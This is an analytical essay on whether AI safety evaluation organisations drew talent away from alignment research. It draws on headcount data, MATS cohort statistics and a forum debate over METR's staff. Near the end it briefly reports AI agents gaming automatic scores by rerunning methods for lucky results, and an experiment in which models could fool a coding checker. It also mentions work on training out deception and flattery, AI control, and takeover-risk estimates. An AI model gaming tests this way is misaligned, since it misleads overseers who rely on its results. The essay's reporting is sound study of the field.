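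Knowing who funds each area does little to show how much of the field went into evaluation. Arb Research lists Open Philanthropy, under its old or new name, as a funder of both capability evaluations and many alignment topics, including interpretability, agents that learn what people want, and methods for reading out what a model knows. Arb describes the funders of capability evaluations as "basically everyone" and those of one branch of interpretability as "everyone, roughly".

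Government funding also mixes evaluation with alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute pays for tests of self-replication and helps fund work on removing dangerous knowledge from models, on lie detectors, and on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme with about three full-time researchers. The budget of an evaluation organisation can therefore include grants for highly theoretical alignment research.

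### What new researchers trained in

Training programmes show where the field was heading, because people who enter through them often stay in the kind of work they learned. MATS, one of the largest, places new researchers with experienced mentors to do research, typically for about ten weeks at first. The table combines its published plans and figures.

| Cohort | Size | Interpretability | Evaluation | Oversight and control |
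|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 fellows | 44% of research | 18% | 17% |
| Summer 2024 (planned) | about 90 fellows | 35% of research | 17% | 27% |
| Winter 2024–25 | about 80 fellows | smaller share | larger share | larger share |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 offers | 8 of 34 streams | 11 of 34 | 13 of 34 |

Oversight and control means methods for supervising AI systems and limiting the harm they could do if misaligned. The size of the first cohort comes from MATS's *Winter 2024*, and the percentages for the first two cohorts come from a comment MATS posted in 2024. The percentages depend on how one classifies a project. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52% of that cohort's presentations featured interpretability, compared with 44% in the comment.

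Interpretability was dominant at MATS at first, but MATS says it deliberately shifted away from interpretability and towards evaluations and oversight for the winter of 2024–25. The change in what newcomers learned was therefore partly a decision by the people running the programme, who thought interpretability had become too large. A critic of evaluation could reasonably blame them for it. But oversight and control, which most people would count as alignment research or close to it, gained at least as much as evaluation did.

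MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) analyzes how the program selected its summer 2026 fellows. It groups them by stream, meaning a mentor or group of mentors with their fellows. Of 34 streams doing empirical research, 11, or 32%, worked on dangerous capability evaluations. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 17% or 18%, which are shares of all the fellows' research, including theory and governance. The analysis also leaves out three streams that withdrew and that of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who selects his fellows separately. Three of the 11 evaluation streams were borderline, including one that combined capability evaluations with control and monitoring. Without those three, the share is 24%. Evaluation's share of MATS probably grew between 2024 and 2026, but by an uncertain amount.

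Applicants showed no special preference for evaluation. In 2026, 699 people applied to at least one stream in evaluation, 627 to at least one in control or oversight, and 604 to at least one in interpretability. MATS (2026) reports that only about 600 applicants from the empirical track reached the stage at which people choose streams, so many must have applied to more than one kind of stream.

MATS also trains only a small share of AI safety fellows. By one estimate, all AI safety fellowships together will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and about 120 of them, or roughly one in twenty, will come from MATS. The other fellowships may have a different mix of topics.

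### Why a growing share doesn't show displacement

Evaluation can take a larger share of a growing field without other areas losing researchers. At MATS, interpretability's planned share fell from 44% to 35% between the winter and summer cohorts of 2024. But the programme grew from 63 fellows to about 90, so the number of people working on interpretability would have risen from about 28 to about 32.

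Across the field as a whole, the number of people doing work other than evaluation also grew. McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. In 2022 METR was still a small team and the other two evaluation organisations did not exist. Evaluation therefore grew from almost nothing to about 100 people, while the rest of the field grew from nearly 300 to about 500.

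Critics could fairly reply that evaluation's share of the field's growth matters more than its share of the total, because most people in the field by 2022 already had a job and the question is where the next few hundred went. About 100 of the 300 extra places were in evaluation, or a third, which is twice its share of the whole field. Among organisations founded since the start of 2023, evaluation's share is higher still, at 100 of 243 FTEs, or 41%.

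Almost all of this comes from a single year. Organisations founded in 2023 have 136 FTEs, of which 100 are at METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute. Organisations founded in 2024 have 83 FTEs, with none in evaluation and 57 in interpretability, about half of those at one company, Goodfire. If evaluation jobs had used up the supply of people who could do technical safety research, it would be surprising for so many interpretability organisations to start up and hire staff the following year. This is only weak evidence against large-scale displacement, because the interpretability organisations might have grown faster with less competition, and because a commercial company like Goodfire can hire people who would never have joined a charity.

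McAleese's data cannot settle the question because he assigns each organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since it was founded. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, its founding year, when it almost certainly had few or none, and 31 at METR from the year it was founded. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 thought the estimate of about 50 people for that year was too high and would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed and said this method was the reason.

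The method also makes displacement almost invisible, because the dataset can show an organisation opening or closing but not shrinking. If ten people had left Redwood Research for METR in 2023, Redwood would still be listed with ten FTEs in 2022, 2023 and 2024, because that is how many it had in 2025.

One area of alignment theory, agent foundations, did shrink while evaluation was growing, from 18 FTEs to 8. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, had ten people in this category until 2024, when McAleese records its technical work as ending. But McAleese's separate list of non-technical organisations includes MIRI from 2024, with five people working on advocacy. MIRI itself had turned to campaigning, so the fall is poor evidence that evaluation organisations had hired its researchers away.

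The main uncertainty is what the 100 evaluators would have done if evaluation jobs had not existed, which neither McAleese's table nor better headcounts can show. They might all have become alignment researchers, giving the rest of the field about 600 people in 2025 instead of 500, or they might have stayed in software companies, universities and the civil service, leaving it at 500.

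## Would evaluation staff otherwise have worked on alignment?

The best evidence on this question comes from a February 2026 argument about METR's staff, in the forum discussion where Habryka criticised if-then commitments. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, replied that METR had taken little of the community's talent, and especially little experienced technical talent. She thought only two or three of its current employees had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. She said she tracked this when hiring because she didn't want to pull people away from other good work.

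A critic who read through METR's staff list disagreed. The critic recognised about half the names as people who had been involved in AI safety for four to eight years, and named 14 who "would likely be working on another related project" if METR had not existed. One was Barnes, who was an alignment researcher at OpenAI in 2019. Others had made grants for AI safety, studied or interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, worked at MIRI, or held summer fellowships at similar institutes. One had worked on AI safety projects as a student. The critic expected that checking every name would turn up more.

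Barnes went through the 14 one by one. She accepted three, including herself, although she thought she and one of the others were not typical examples. She had not been counting a former grantmaker but agreed that doing so was reasonable, and she was unsure whether another person's earlier job had been full-time.

Barnes did not count the other nine. Three had not done technical work. METR had hired one straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science. As far as she knew, two more had never held a full-time safety job. One had worked mainly on policy and at an unrelated company, and had done some part-time contract work on debate between AI systems. The last had made grants, which she was fairly sure was far from a full-time job. She also added a person the critic had missed, whom she considered the clearest example.

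Her answers therefore add up to four people, or six with the two doubtful cases, more than the two or three she first claimed. She edited her first comment to say she meant full-time roles, and admitted that the original wording was an overstatement. But she still thought METR had not greatly reduced the supply of technical safety researchers. The critic agreed about the overstatement and did not pursue the count further.

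### Having held a job and finding another one

Barnes asked whether someone had already held a full-time job in technical safety, while the critic asked whether that person would have found other work in the field. The opportunity-cost argument depends instead on *p*, the chance that an evaluator would have done alignment research if evaluation jobs had not existed.

Barnes's test leaves out newcomers. The recent graduate had no safety job to give up, but someone who spent their student years on AI safety might easily have gone into interpretability, the largest topic at MATS in the winter of 2023–24. The test can also count people who were about to leave alignment research anyway.

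The critic's test includes too many people. A grantmaker's next "related project" would probably have been more grantmaking, and someone from policy would probably have stayed in policy. They may have given up valuable work to join METR, but not alignment research. Barnes also said that personal circumstances had made other jobs difficult, at least temporarily, for more than one person on the list. METR took little away from alignment research by hiring them, whatever their history in the field.

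Nine seems a better guess at *p* than either three or 14. At least six of the critic's 14 came from grantmaking, policy or other non-technical work. That leaves eight with some background in technical research, and Barnes's addition makes nine. Not all nine would have gone into alignment, but a few people whom the critic didn't recognise might have.

### How many people alignment research may have lost

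McAleese counts 31 full-time-equivalent staff at METR, 100 at the three main evaluation organisations, and 504 in the rest of technical AI safety. The table applies METR's share to all 100 evaluators.

| Way of counting | People at METR | Share of 31 | Out of 100 evaluators | Compared with the other 504 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes's first estimate, upper end | 3 | 10% | 10 | 2% |
| Barnes's case-by-case answers | 4 to 6 | 13–19% | 13 to 19 | 3–4% |
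| People with a technical research background | 9 | 29% | 29 | 6% |
| The critic's list | 14 | 45% | 45 | 9% |

So if METR is typical, evaluation drew between 10 and 45 people away from the rest of the field. The rest of the field grew by about 200 people between 2022 and 2025, or roughly 67 a year, so this is two to eight months' growth. Even if every evaluator would otherwise have worked there, that group of 504 would have been only about 20% larger.

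The 45% figure is probably too high even on the critic's terms. McAleese counted technical staff, but three of the 14 were not technical, and without them the share falls to 35%. His count also dates from 2025, and if METR had grown by the time of the argument, all the percentages in the table should be a little lower.

A more serious problem is that METR employs fewer than a third of the 100 evaluators. Alignment could have lost as few as three researchers if none of the other 69 would have worked on it, or as many as 83 if all of them would have. METR's staff list can't narrow that range, and there are several reasons to think METR is not typical.

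Barnes was trying not to hire people away from other safety work. Other evaluation organisations may have been less careful about this, or may have thought evaluation was the better use of an experienced researcher. Apollo, which began with both an interpretability team and an evaluation team, probably had a larger share of people who would otherwise have done alignment research.

The share of staff who would otherwise have worked on alignment could be higher or lower at UK AISI, the largest of the three, than at METR. Hogarth (2024) announced in *Third progress report* that the institute had hired 23 technical researchers and wanted a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Finding that many among the few hundred people then working on technical safety would have been hard, so the institute probably recruited from outside that group too. Of its two new research directors, Geoffrey Irving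 had led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield was a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. Some of the institute's staff also worked on alignment after they joined, so alignment research did not lose them.

METR's current staff may not be typical of its earlier staff. Two of the people whom Barnes accepted, or nearly accepted, had joined very recently, so METR may have employed even fewer experienced safety researchers in 2023 and 2024, when evaluation organisations were growing fastest. But a list of current staff leaves out anyone who gave up alignment research to join METR and has since left.

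### Anthropic hired more of the experienced researchers

In the same exchange, Barnes listed 30 experienced safety researchers at Anthropic from memory when comparing it with METR. She expected to be wrong about roughly two. Twenty-one had worked on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had worked full time on safety at universities or nonprofits.

By the same standard, METR had four. Anthropic is far larger, so these people may well make up a smaller share of its staff, but the effect on alignment research depends on how many of them there are.

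Another participant agreed that METR had not significantly harmed the supply of technical safety researchers. This person thought Anthropic had harmed it massively and Google DeepMind moderately, with DeepMind's harm partly offset because many of its researchers preferred to live in London anyway. Habryka accepted that METR had taken less talent than Anthropic or OpenAI, but ranked METR and Apollo next after the AI companies.

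Alignment research may not have lost the people who went to Anthropic. Jan Leike and Chris Olah, two of the best-known people on Barnes's list, went on to lead alignment and interpretability research there. Most of the 30 had also come from other AI companies, so their moves changed their employer more than the kind of work they did. The nine who came from universities and nonprofits are a better measure of what independent research lost, and that is still more than twice METR's four.

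Researchers who move to a company may also end up working on a narrower range of ideas. Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, gives this as one reason for its independence. Its founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that even a researcher who joins a company to try something different is likely to be drawn into more urgent work. If they are right, a theorist who joins Anthropic may contribute less to alignment than they would have elsewhere, even if they still work on it every day. The founders have an interest in making this argument because they want to recruit the same people.

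Given Anthropic's hiring, evaluation is unlikely to be the main cause of any shortage of experienced alignment researchers, though this doesn't reduce the number of people who went to METR. Some of METR's staff would probably have gone to Anthropic instead, and whether that would have been a gain for alignment depends on which team they would have joined.

### Beth Barnes

A headcount gives every researcher equal weight, which is a poor assumption in a very small field. Losing one person would remove about 8% of the 12 people in alignment theory, compared with 0.2% of the 504 people outside the evaluation organisations. Losing a few leading researchers could therefore matter more than everything in the table above.

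Barnes's move to evaluations was a smaller change than her job title at OpenAI suggests, because much of her alignment work was already a form of evaluation. She worked on supervision techniques at OpenAI, but her METR biography also mentions checking coding models for misalignment before release and forecasting the progress of deep learning with DeepMind's chief scientist. She calls herself an alignment researcher on her forum profile, although she says in a comment there that her team is assessing dangerous capabilities "rather than alignment".

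Barnes has said more about why METR should exist than about why she left OpenAI. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says METR's purpose is to keep AI from taking the world by surprise, though he expects it will anyway.

Her decision probably mattered more because of the organisation she built than because of the research she stopped doing. She created jobs at METR, and if some of the people who took them would otherwise have done alignment research, their absence from that field is partly a result of her choice. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), so for a time one of the few organisations devoted to alignment theory was also building what became a leading evaluation organisation. METR announced its separation from ARC in September 2023.

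### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, is the clearest case of a leading alignment researcher who left for evaluation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then ran ARC, and in April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that he would be head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute.

This was an evaluation job. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, said on its staff page *Paul Christiano (Fed)* that he would design and run tests of the most advanced models, focusing on capabilities that matter for national security. When one forum reader worried that a standards agency was a bad home for alignment research, another replied that there was no sign Christiano would be doing any.

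Without the government job, Christiano would most likely have stayed at ARC, so his *p* was close to 1. He was also one of the most productive alignment researchers. A staff page at ARC lists only five full-time researchers, including him. Losing the founder of such a small team matters much more than losing one employee of a large company.

In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director and explained why. He estimated a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would fail before AI became broadly superhuman. In that case people would need a new approach quickly, in the middle of a crisis, and he thought theorists could do much of the thinking in advance. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimated that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

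Christiano considered this an exceptional opportunity that very few others could match. He also thought people in AI safety undervalued this kind of work. If he is right, alignment lost a lot when he spent about two years in government.

These estimates call for caution because Christiano published them in a post that also advertised jobs at ARC, which gave him a reason to present its prospects well. They also describe ARC in 2026, when it had a specific technical bet that he thought had a good chance of visibly failing within six to twelve months. The work may have looked less promising in 2024, and an extra two years of his time then might have achieved less than two years would now.

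His departure may have influenced other people. The critic who listed METR's staff said they no longer considered technical talent vastly more important than other kinds after MIRI gave up on solving the full alignment problem and Christiano stopped working on alignment theory. When such a prominent researcher leaves a line of work, others may conclude that it is hopeless and stay away. Some of them may never have worked in evaluation, so a headcount of evaluators would not include them.

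Christiano still works for the government one day a week, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he also joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, which takes some of his time but has little to do with evaluation jobs. Senior researchers are often asked to take such roles, and without the US institute, another advisory role might have taken him away from theory for part of those two years.

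### Geoffrey Irving

Irving's move from Google DeepMind to UK AISI looks similar at first. He had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He accepted the research director job in December 2023 and started in April 2024.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for his decision. He thought safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so he wanted governments to understand the risks and help developers coordinate. He also thought he could achieve more at the institute than on a company's safety team. He wrote that every part of safety was short of people, but that the shortage was even greater in technical work close to policy, particularly among senior researchers. All but one of the many people he consulted thought he should go. He accepted that it would be bad if all technical safety researchers did the same.

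Irving knew what alignment research would lose if he left DeepMind, but judged that the institute would gain more. He also had another reason to leave, which was that safety work inside an AI company can speed up AI progress. He often found the arguments for doing this work convincing, but was uneasy living with them from day to day. This makes it harder to guess what he would otherwise have done, since he might not have stayed at DeepMind for long even without the offer of a government job.

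Irving didn't spend most of his time on evaluations either. While deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if other people already had evaluations covered. When asked for his own ideas, he wrote a long list on a whiteboard. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he estimates that safety cases took about 80% of his technical advising at first. These are structured arguments that a system is safe, and in particular that people will not lose control of it. By the end he was spending about 20% of his time on alignment and 80% on advising most of the institute's research teams.

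When Irving left DeepMind, he saw the move as "setting aside technical safety research", because he believed that most of the safety work he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which had the largest models and full access to them. In 2026 he called that view "a bad take". He had come to think that independent organisations could do far more than he had realised, and that companies' safety teams were choosing from a narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

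Much of the evidence in this debate consists of people's guesses about what they or their colleagues would otherwise have done. Irving's change of mind is a reason to treat those guesses with caution, because he was one of the best-informed people in the field and, by his own account, still misjudged the alternatives open to him.

In 2026 he decided to leave UK AISI for family reasons and move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the institute's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, a group working on the theory of how neural networks learn, to found a nonprofit called Sequent. They soon renamed it Resolution. It plans to pursue several kinds of alignment theory at once, automate as much of the research as it can, and initially raise $100 million to $150 million.

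Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Even the lower figure is close to the 45 people the field would have lost to evaluation if the critic's list were typical. But Resolution would not add that many people to alignment research, because some of its staff will come from other alignment organisations. It wants experienced researchers and does not plan to take on people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that people qualified to start new organisations are scarce and that their own recruiting may worsen the shortage. An alignment organisation can therefore also take scarce researchers from other alignment work.

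Irving and Christiano were each away from full-time alignment jobs for about two years, and both returned to lead organisations devoted to alignment theory. Their moves therefore look more like long secondments than permanent losses. Two years is still a long time if superintelligence arrives within a few years, which Resolution's founders think is possible.

### From Apollo to Goodfire

Some prominent researchers at Apollo moved in the opposite direction. Lee Sharkey, a co-founder who led its interpretability research, left in 2025 for Goodfire, an interpretability company. Several colleagues from Apollo's interpretability team also moved to Goodfire.

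Sharkey and his colleagues at Apollo had been doing interpretability all along, so evaluation had not taken them from alignment research. Apollo may even have helped by giving them a place to start. However, a headcount that assigns each organisation to a single field would have counted Sharkey as an evaluator until he left Apollo, and as an interpretability researcher from then on.

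## Is skilled safety talent scarce enough for a departure to matter?

AI safety has far more applicants than places. MATS, a training programme for new researchers, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, or 5.7%, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) cites unpublished figures showing that many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. So when a newcomer chooses METR over an alignment post, many others want that post.

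Employers nevertheless complain that they can't find enough people who can lead research, because most applicants are junior. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Because their senior staff had little time to spare, many organisations would hire only people who could work almost unsupervised from the start.

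A field with 25 senior researchers who could each supervise four juniors would have room for 100 juniors, whether 300 people applied or 3,000. If a junior left for an evaluation organisation, another applicant would take the place. If a senior researcher left, the field would lose that person's work and might lose four junior places as well.

Job advertisements show the same pattern. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations in June 2026. About 46% had explicitly senior titles, and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. The project was small, and it doesn't measure the shortage of senior researchers specifically, because its senior titles include jobs such as chief of staff.

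### How good is the runner-up?

How much a departure matters depends on the gap in ability between the person who left and their replacement. *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, simulates hiring under two assumptions about ability. If ability varies like height, the two best applicants in a large pool are nearly equal. If it varies like income, with a few people far ahead of the rest, the gap between the top two widens as more people apply, because a larger pool is more likely to contain someone extraordinary. The charity suspected that ability in research varies more like income, but was unsure.

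The gap between the best applicant and the runner-up can widen without lowering *r*, because *r* is the share of the missing output that the replacement makes up. Suppose output follows a log-normal distribution, as incomes roughly do, and someone one standard deviation above the middle produces 2.7 times as much as the median applicant. In a pool of 100, the best applicant typically produces about 12 times as much as the median and the runner-up about 8.5 times. In a pool of 1,000, they produce about 25 and 19 times as much. The gap grows from about 4 to about 6 times the median, but the runner-up's output rises from 70% to 75% of the best applicant's.

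Losing an exceptional researcher can still be a large loss when *r* is high. If a researcher is five times as productive as a typical one and *r* is 0.7, the field loses 5 × 0.3, or the output of 1.5 typical researchers.

Employers' estimates give a similar *r*. The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* collected estimates from leaders in effective altruism, a movement that funds and staffs much of AI safety. On average, they valued a junior hire at $272,222 more than an empty post, and their first choice at $88,737 more than their second. For senior hires, the figures were $1,450,000 and $455,278. The runner-up therefore provides about two thirds of the value at either level, but losing the first choice costs about five times as much for a senior post.

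Few people answered the survey, and not all of them worked on AI safety. Employers who have just worked hard to choose someone may also exaggerate how much better that person is, which would make the true *r* higher. But 80,000 Hours found that some employers leave a post empty if their first choice declines, in which case *r* is zero.

The estimates from METR's staff list suggest that evaluation may have drawn away 10 to 45 people. If two thirds is about right, that is like losing about 3 to 15 typical researchers. The loss would be larger if the people who left were unusually good or if nobody filled their posts.

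For newcomers, *r* is probably much closer to 1. When someone turns down a place in a programme that admits many people, the programme loses only the difference between the last person it accepts and the first it rejects. In 80,000 Hours' income-like simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 108 of the 126 people with offers for summer 2026 accepted, and 63 people were on the waiting list, more than three for each person who didn't accept.

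MATS probably couldn't have told many of those people apart. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. According to the analysis, fine ranking within the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork. A coding test predicted who got in, but MATS found no sign over three cohorts that it predicted how mentors would rate them. These studies cover only people who were admitted, so the same information might do better at separating strong applicants from weak ones.

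When an experienced researcher leaves, the organisation loses someone whose colleagues already know how good they are, and it has to guess how good a replacement will be. In the 2025 interviews, employers said they trusted having worked with a candidate, or a strong reference from a colleague who had, more than credentials, job interviews or publications.

### Engineers outside the field

Some people who could replace a departing safety researcher have never worked in AI safety. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for such people among the 3.27 million employees of 403 firms that offer machine-learning consultancy. They used keywords and language models to search LinkedIn profiles for people who could, for example, train a language model from scratch or write working code from a description of a method. Their central estimate was 1,121 people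 (80% confidence interval 252 to 3,165), nearly twice the number in technical AI safety.

On a test set, the method wrongly accepted about 7% of unqualified people. Without correction, that error rate would produce more than 200,000 false positives among three million employees, so the estimate depends heavily on the study's starting assumptions about how rare qualified people are. The method also found only nine qualified people among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which Schons and colleagues considered implausibly low.

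They also tested whether companies could do the work. They approached 97, more than half of which were not among the 403 consultancies. Twenty applied, and eight took part in a trial. The equivalent of two full-time people had three days to build and test a method for making a model forget information in stages. Three companies earned a recommendation, each scoring above 90%, and two more earned a conditional one. No alignment researchers attempted the task for comparison, but the results of these five companies suggest that outside engineers can do difficult technical safety work.

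Even very competent consulting firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the project's goals. Consultants could replace a research engineer who had gone to METR, at $45 to $350 an hour among the firms that charged, but hiring more of them would take up more of the senior researchers' time.

### What else holds alignment research back

If alignment organisations can't use more people, losing some applicants to evaluation matters little. Employers most often cite supervision as the limit on how many people they can use, although MATS has had no trouble finding people willing to mentor. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to be mentors in 2025, and that the summer programme had 57 mentors for 98 fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors and 120 fellows. But mentoring someone for ten weeks is a much smaller commitment than employing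 them, so organisations could still lack the senior staff to take fellows on afterwards.

There is some evidence that good juniors are scarce too. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Their organisers may have found too few good applicants, or may have missed some, since some programmes have little time to assess each of several thousand applications. In the first case a departure matters even at junior level, while in the second the fellowships could fill their places by selecting better.

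Managers are also scarce. MATS's first report on hiring, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 interviews and sorts researchers into three types. "Connectors" produce original ideas that link theory to experiments, "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and "Amplifiers" manage people and projects. Organisations came to strongly need Amplifiers as they approached about 20 staff. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS described training them as an easy way to build up the field. A good research manager needn't be a great researcher, so organisations can recruit managers from other industries, but in 2024 too few were making the move.

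Connectors are much harder to replace. yams and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to hire them from outside AI safety, because the best preparation is to spend a long time thinking about the subject with others who are doing the same. For someone like Paul Christiano, one of their examples, *r* may be close to zero, at least for several years.

Yet few organisations wanted more Connectors in 2024. Most small groups existed to pursue one founder's ideas and needed Iterators to test them. One interviewee complained that plenty of "idea guys" didn't have very good ideas. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. So the field may have had too many inexperienced people with research ideas and still have suffered from losing one of the few with good ones.

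A lack of money limits some alignment groups. In 2024, organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of funding, and in 2026 only a few dozen people worldwide were making grants for AI safety, too few for the field's needs. A group that can't pay another salary loses nobody when a promising applicant joins METR. In 2025, some larger organisations were instead held back by internal limits on hiring, even though they had enough people to supervise new staff.

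Computing power seems less of a constraint, at least for small experiments. MATS offers each fellow $24,000 worth of computing power, and the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* describes funding of about $15,000 a month. But outsiders can't easily do safety work that requires changing a company's production models, even if they can afford the computing power.

### Did evaluation bring new people in?

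Evaluation jobs may also have increased the supply of alignment researchers by giving engineers an easier way into AI safety. MATS found that AI companies mostly use their existing engineers to build safety methods into products, but will consider outsiders for safety research if they know how to evaluate language models. An engineer who left an ordinary software company for an evaluation organisation could therefore move into alignment later.

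If METR is typical, about 71 of every 100 evaluators started without a background in technical safety research. If a fifth of those 71 eventually moved into alignment, the field would gain about 14 people, close to the 13 to 19 that Barnes's answers suggest it lost. Nobody seems to have published how many have done so.

Even an equal number of newcomers wouldn't make up for the loss immediately. If juniors are easy to replace, an extra one adds little, and alignment research benefits mainly when some newcomers can lead projects and supervise others. That takes years, and evaluation organisations will try to keep their experienced people because they need them just as much.

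Engineers can also enter AI safety through fellowships. For autumn 2026 MATS welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience, and Anthropic's fellowship doesn't require previous experience. Some of the engineers whom evaluation attracted might have entered through these programmes instead. But a fellowship that rejects more than nine in ten applicants can't admit everyone who would have been useful, and organisations that do evaluations give some of the others a chance.

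### What changes when AI does the research engineering

In Schons and colleagues' 2025 trial, AI agents using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 30% and 40%, failing every time. That result is already out of date, because the companies had six person-days for the task and by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

AI agents can now do some alignment research with little help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on training a strong model with a weaker model's answers, a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Two researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five more days on it and closed 97% of the gap, for about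 $18,000. But when Anthropic applied the agents' best method to one of its production models, the improvement was not statistically significant.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with 28 researchers who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours each to suggest ways to train out faults such as deception and flattery. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults the researchers tackled. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

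The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they could test and improve their methods while the people could not. Their winning score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. A second experiment is more relevant to the scarcity of senior researchers. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. They found no clear difference in the results, so experienced researchers' sense of what to try added nothing measurable on these problems.

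All of these problems came with an automatic score. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the tests and refine the most promising results, while agents search for methods. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. Anthropic likewise suggests that the main shortage in alignment research could shift from good ideas to reliable ways of checking them. If so, designing tests, which many evaluators do for a living, becomes one of the scarcer skills in alignment too.

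In ordinary engineering, AI tools seem to widen the gap between senior and junior staff. The managers MATS interviewed said that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and produce software that someone has to rewrite. In 2025 they predicted that they would need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, which fits the experiments. The *r* of a research engineer is rising because agents can do more of the work that engineer would have done. Losing someone who can choose a worthwhile problem and recognise a false result may come to matter more, since that person could have directed many agents.

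None of this could have helped in 2023 and 2024, when evaluation organisations were growing fastest. Some experiments that nobody had time for then are easy to run now, so those were only delayed by two or three years. Missed supervision is harder to make up. A junior who found no supervisor in 2023 may not be ready to lead a project today, and employers say they lack project leaders.

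## Can an evaluation researcher do alignment research equally well?

Many evaluators could probably do experimental alignment research on language models about as well as the people who do it now, because much of the daily work is the same. Very few could do alignment theory. Nobody seems to have measured how evaluators perform after switching, so the best evidence comes from comparing the two kinds of job and from studies of scientists in other fields who changed topic.

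### What METR hires people to do

Most of the work in METR's job adverts is engineering. In 2024 METR was hiring people to test whether AI could automate AI research, and its advert *Machine Learning Research Engineer/Scientist* lists their duties as building tasks that can show whether a model is dangerous, running experiments on how elicitation affects the results, running the evaluations, and improving other researchers' tools.

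METR thought that former founders, chief technology officers and engineering managers might suit a senior job creating evaluations. It also wanted "good research direction", by which it largely meant weighing how informative an evaluation would be against the effort of building and running it. Software engineers worked on a platform that METR compared to a hundred containers (sealed-off software environments) running agents in parallel. METR once listed ten openings on its website, of which four were in operations and only two had "researcher" in the title.

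Some evaluation work is closer to experimental psychology or economics. METR advertised for a senior researcher to lead large human-subject experiments measuring how AI agents affect research and development. Someone who can do that could also run alignment experiments in which people judge a debate between two AI systems.

METR was looking mostly for experimenters and managers (MATS's Iterators and Amplifiers), and alignment organisations wanted both in 2024. Many evaluators could therefore have filled open jobs at alignment organisations, even if few could have set a new research direction.

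### Which skills carry over

Research on training methods probably has the most in common with evaluation. Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, for example, required coding exercises with a checker that a model could fool, a way to spot the cheating, and tests for sabotage. METR's staff do similar work when they build tasks and review suspicious runs. An evaluator might not have practised training a large model or working out which part of the training changed its behaviour. A good machine-learning engineer can learn both but would probably be slow at first.

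Less of an evaluator's skill carries over to interpretability, because evaluators can do most of their job without looking inside the model. To replace "Texas" with "California" in a model's reasoning, Anthropic's researchers first had to find how the network represented each state, using mathematical methods that evaluators rarely need. But MATS fellows have produced interpretability research in about ten weeks, so a capable programmer can start contributing fairly soon, though learning to choose good problems presumably takes much longer.

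Hardly any evaluation skills carry over to theoretical alignment research. For example, proving that an honest debater can win without an impossible amount of computation requires training in theoretical computer science, which years of running AI agents don't provide. A few evaluators have such training anyway, including the person METR hired partway through a doctorate in the subject, and their *f* depends on what they knew before they started evaluation work.

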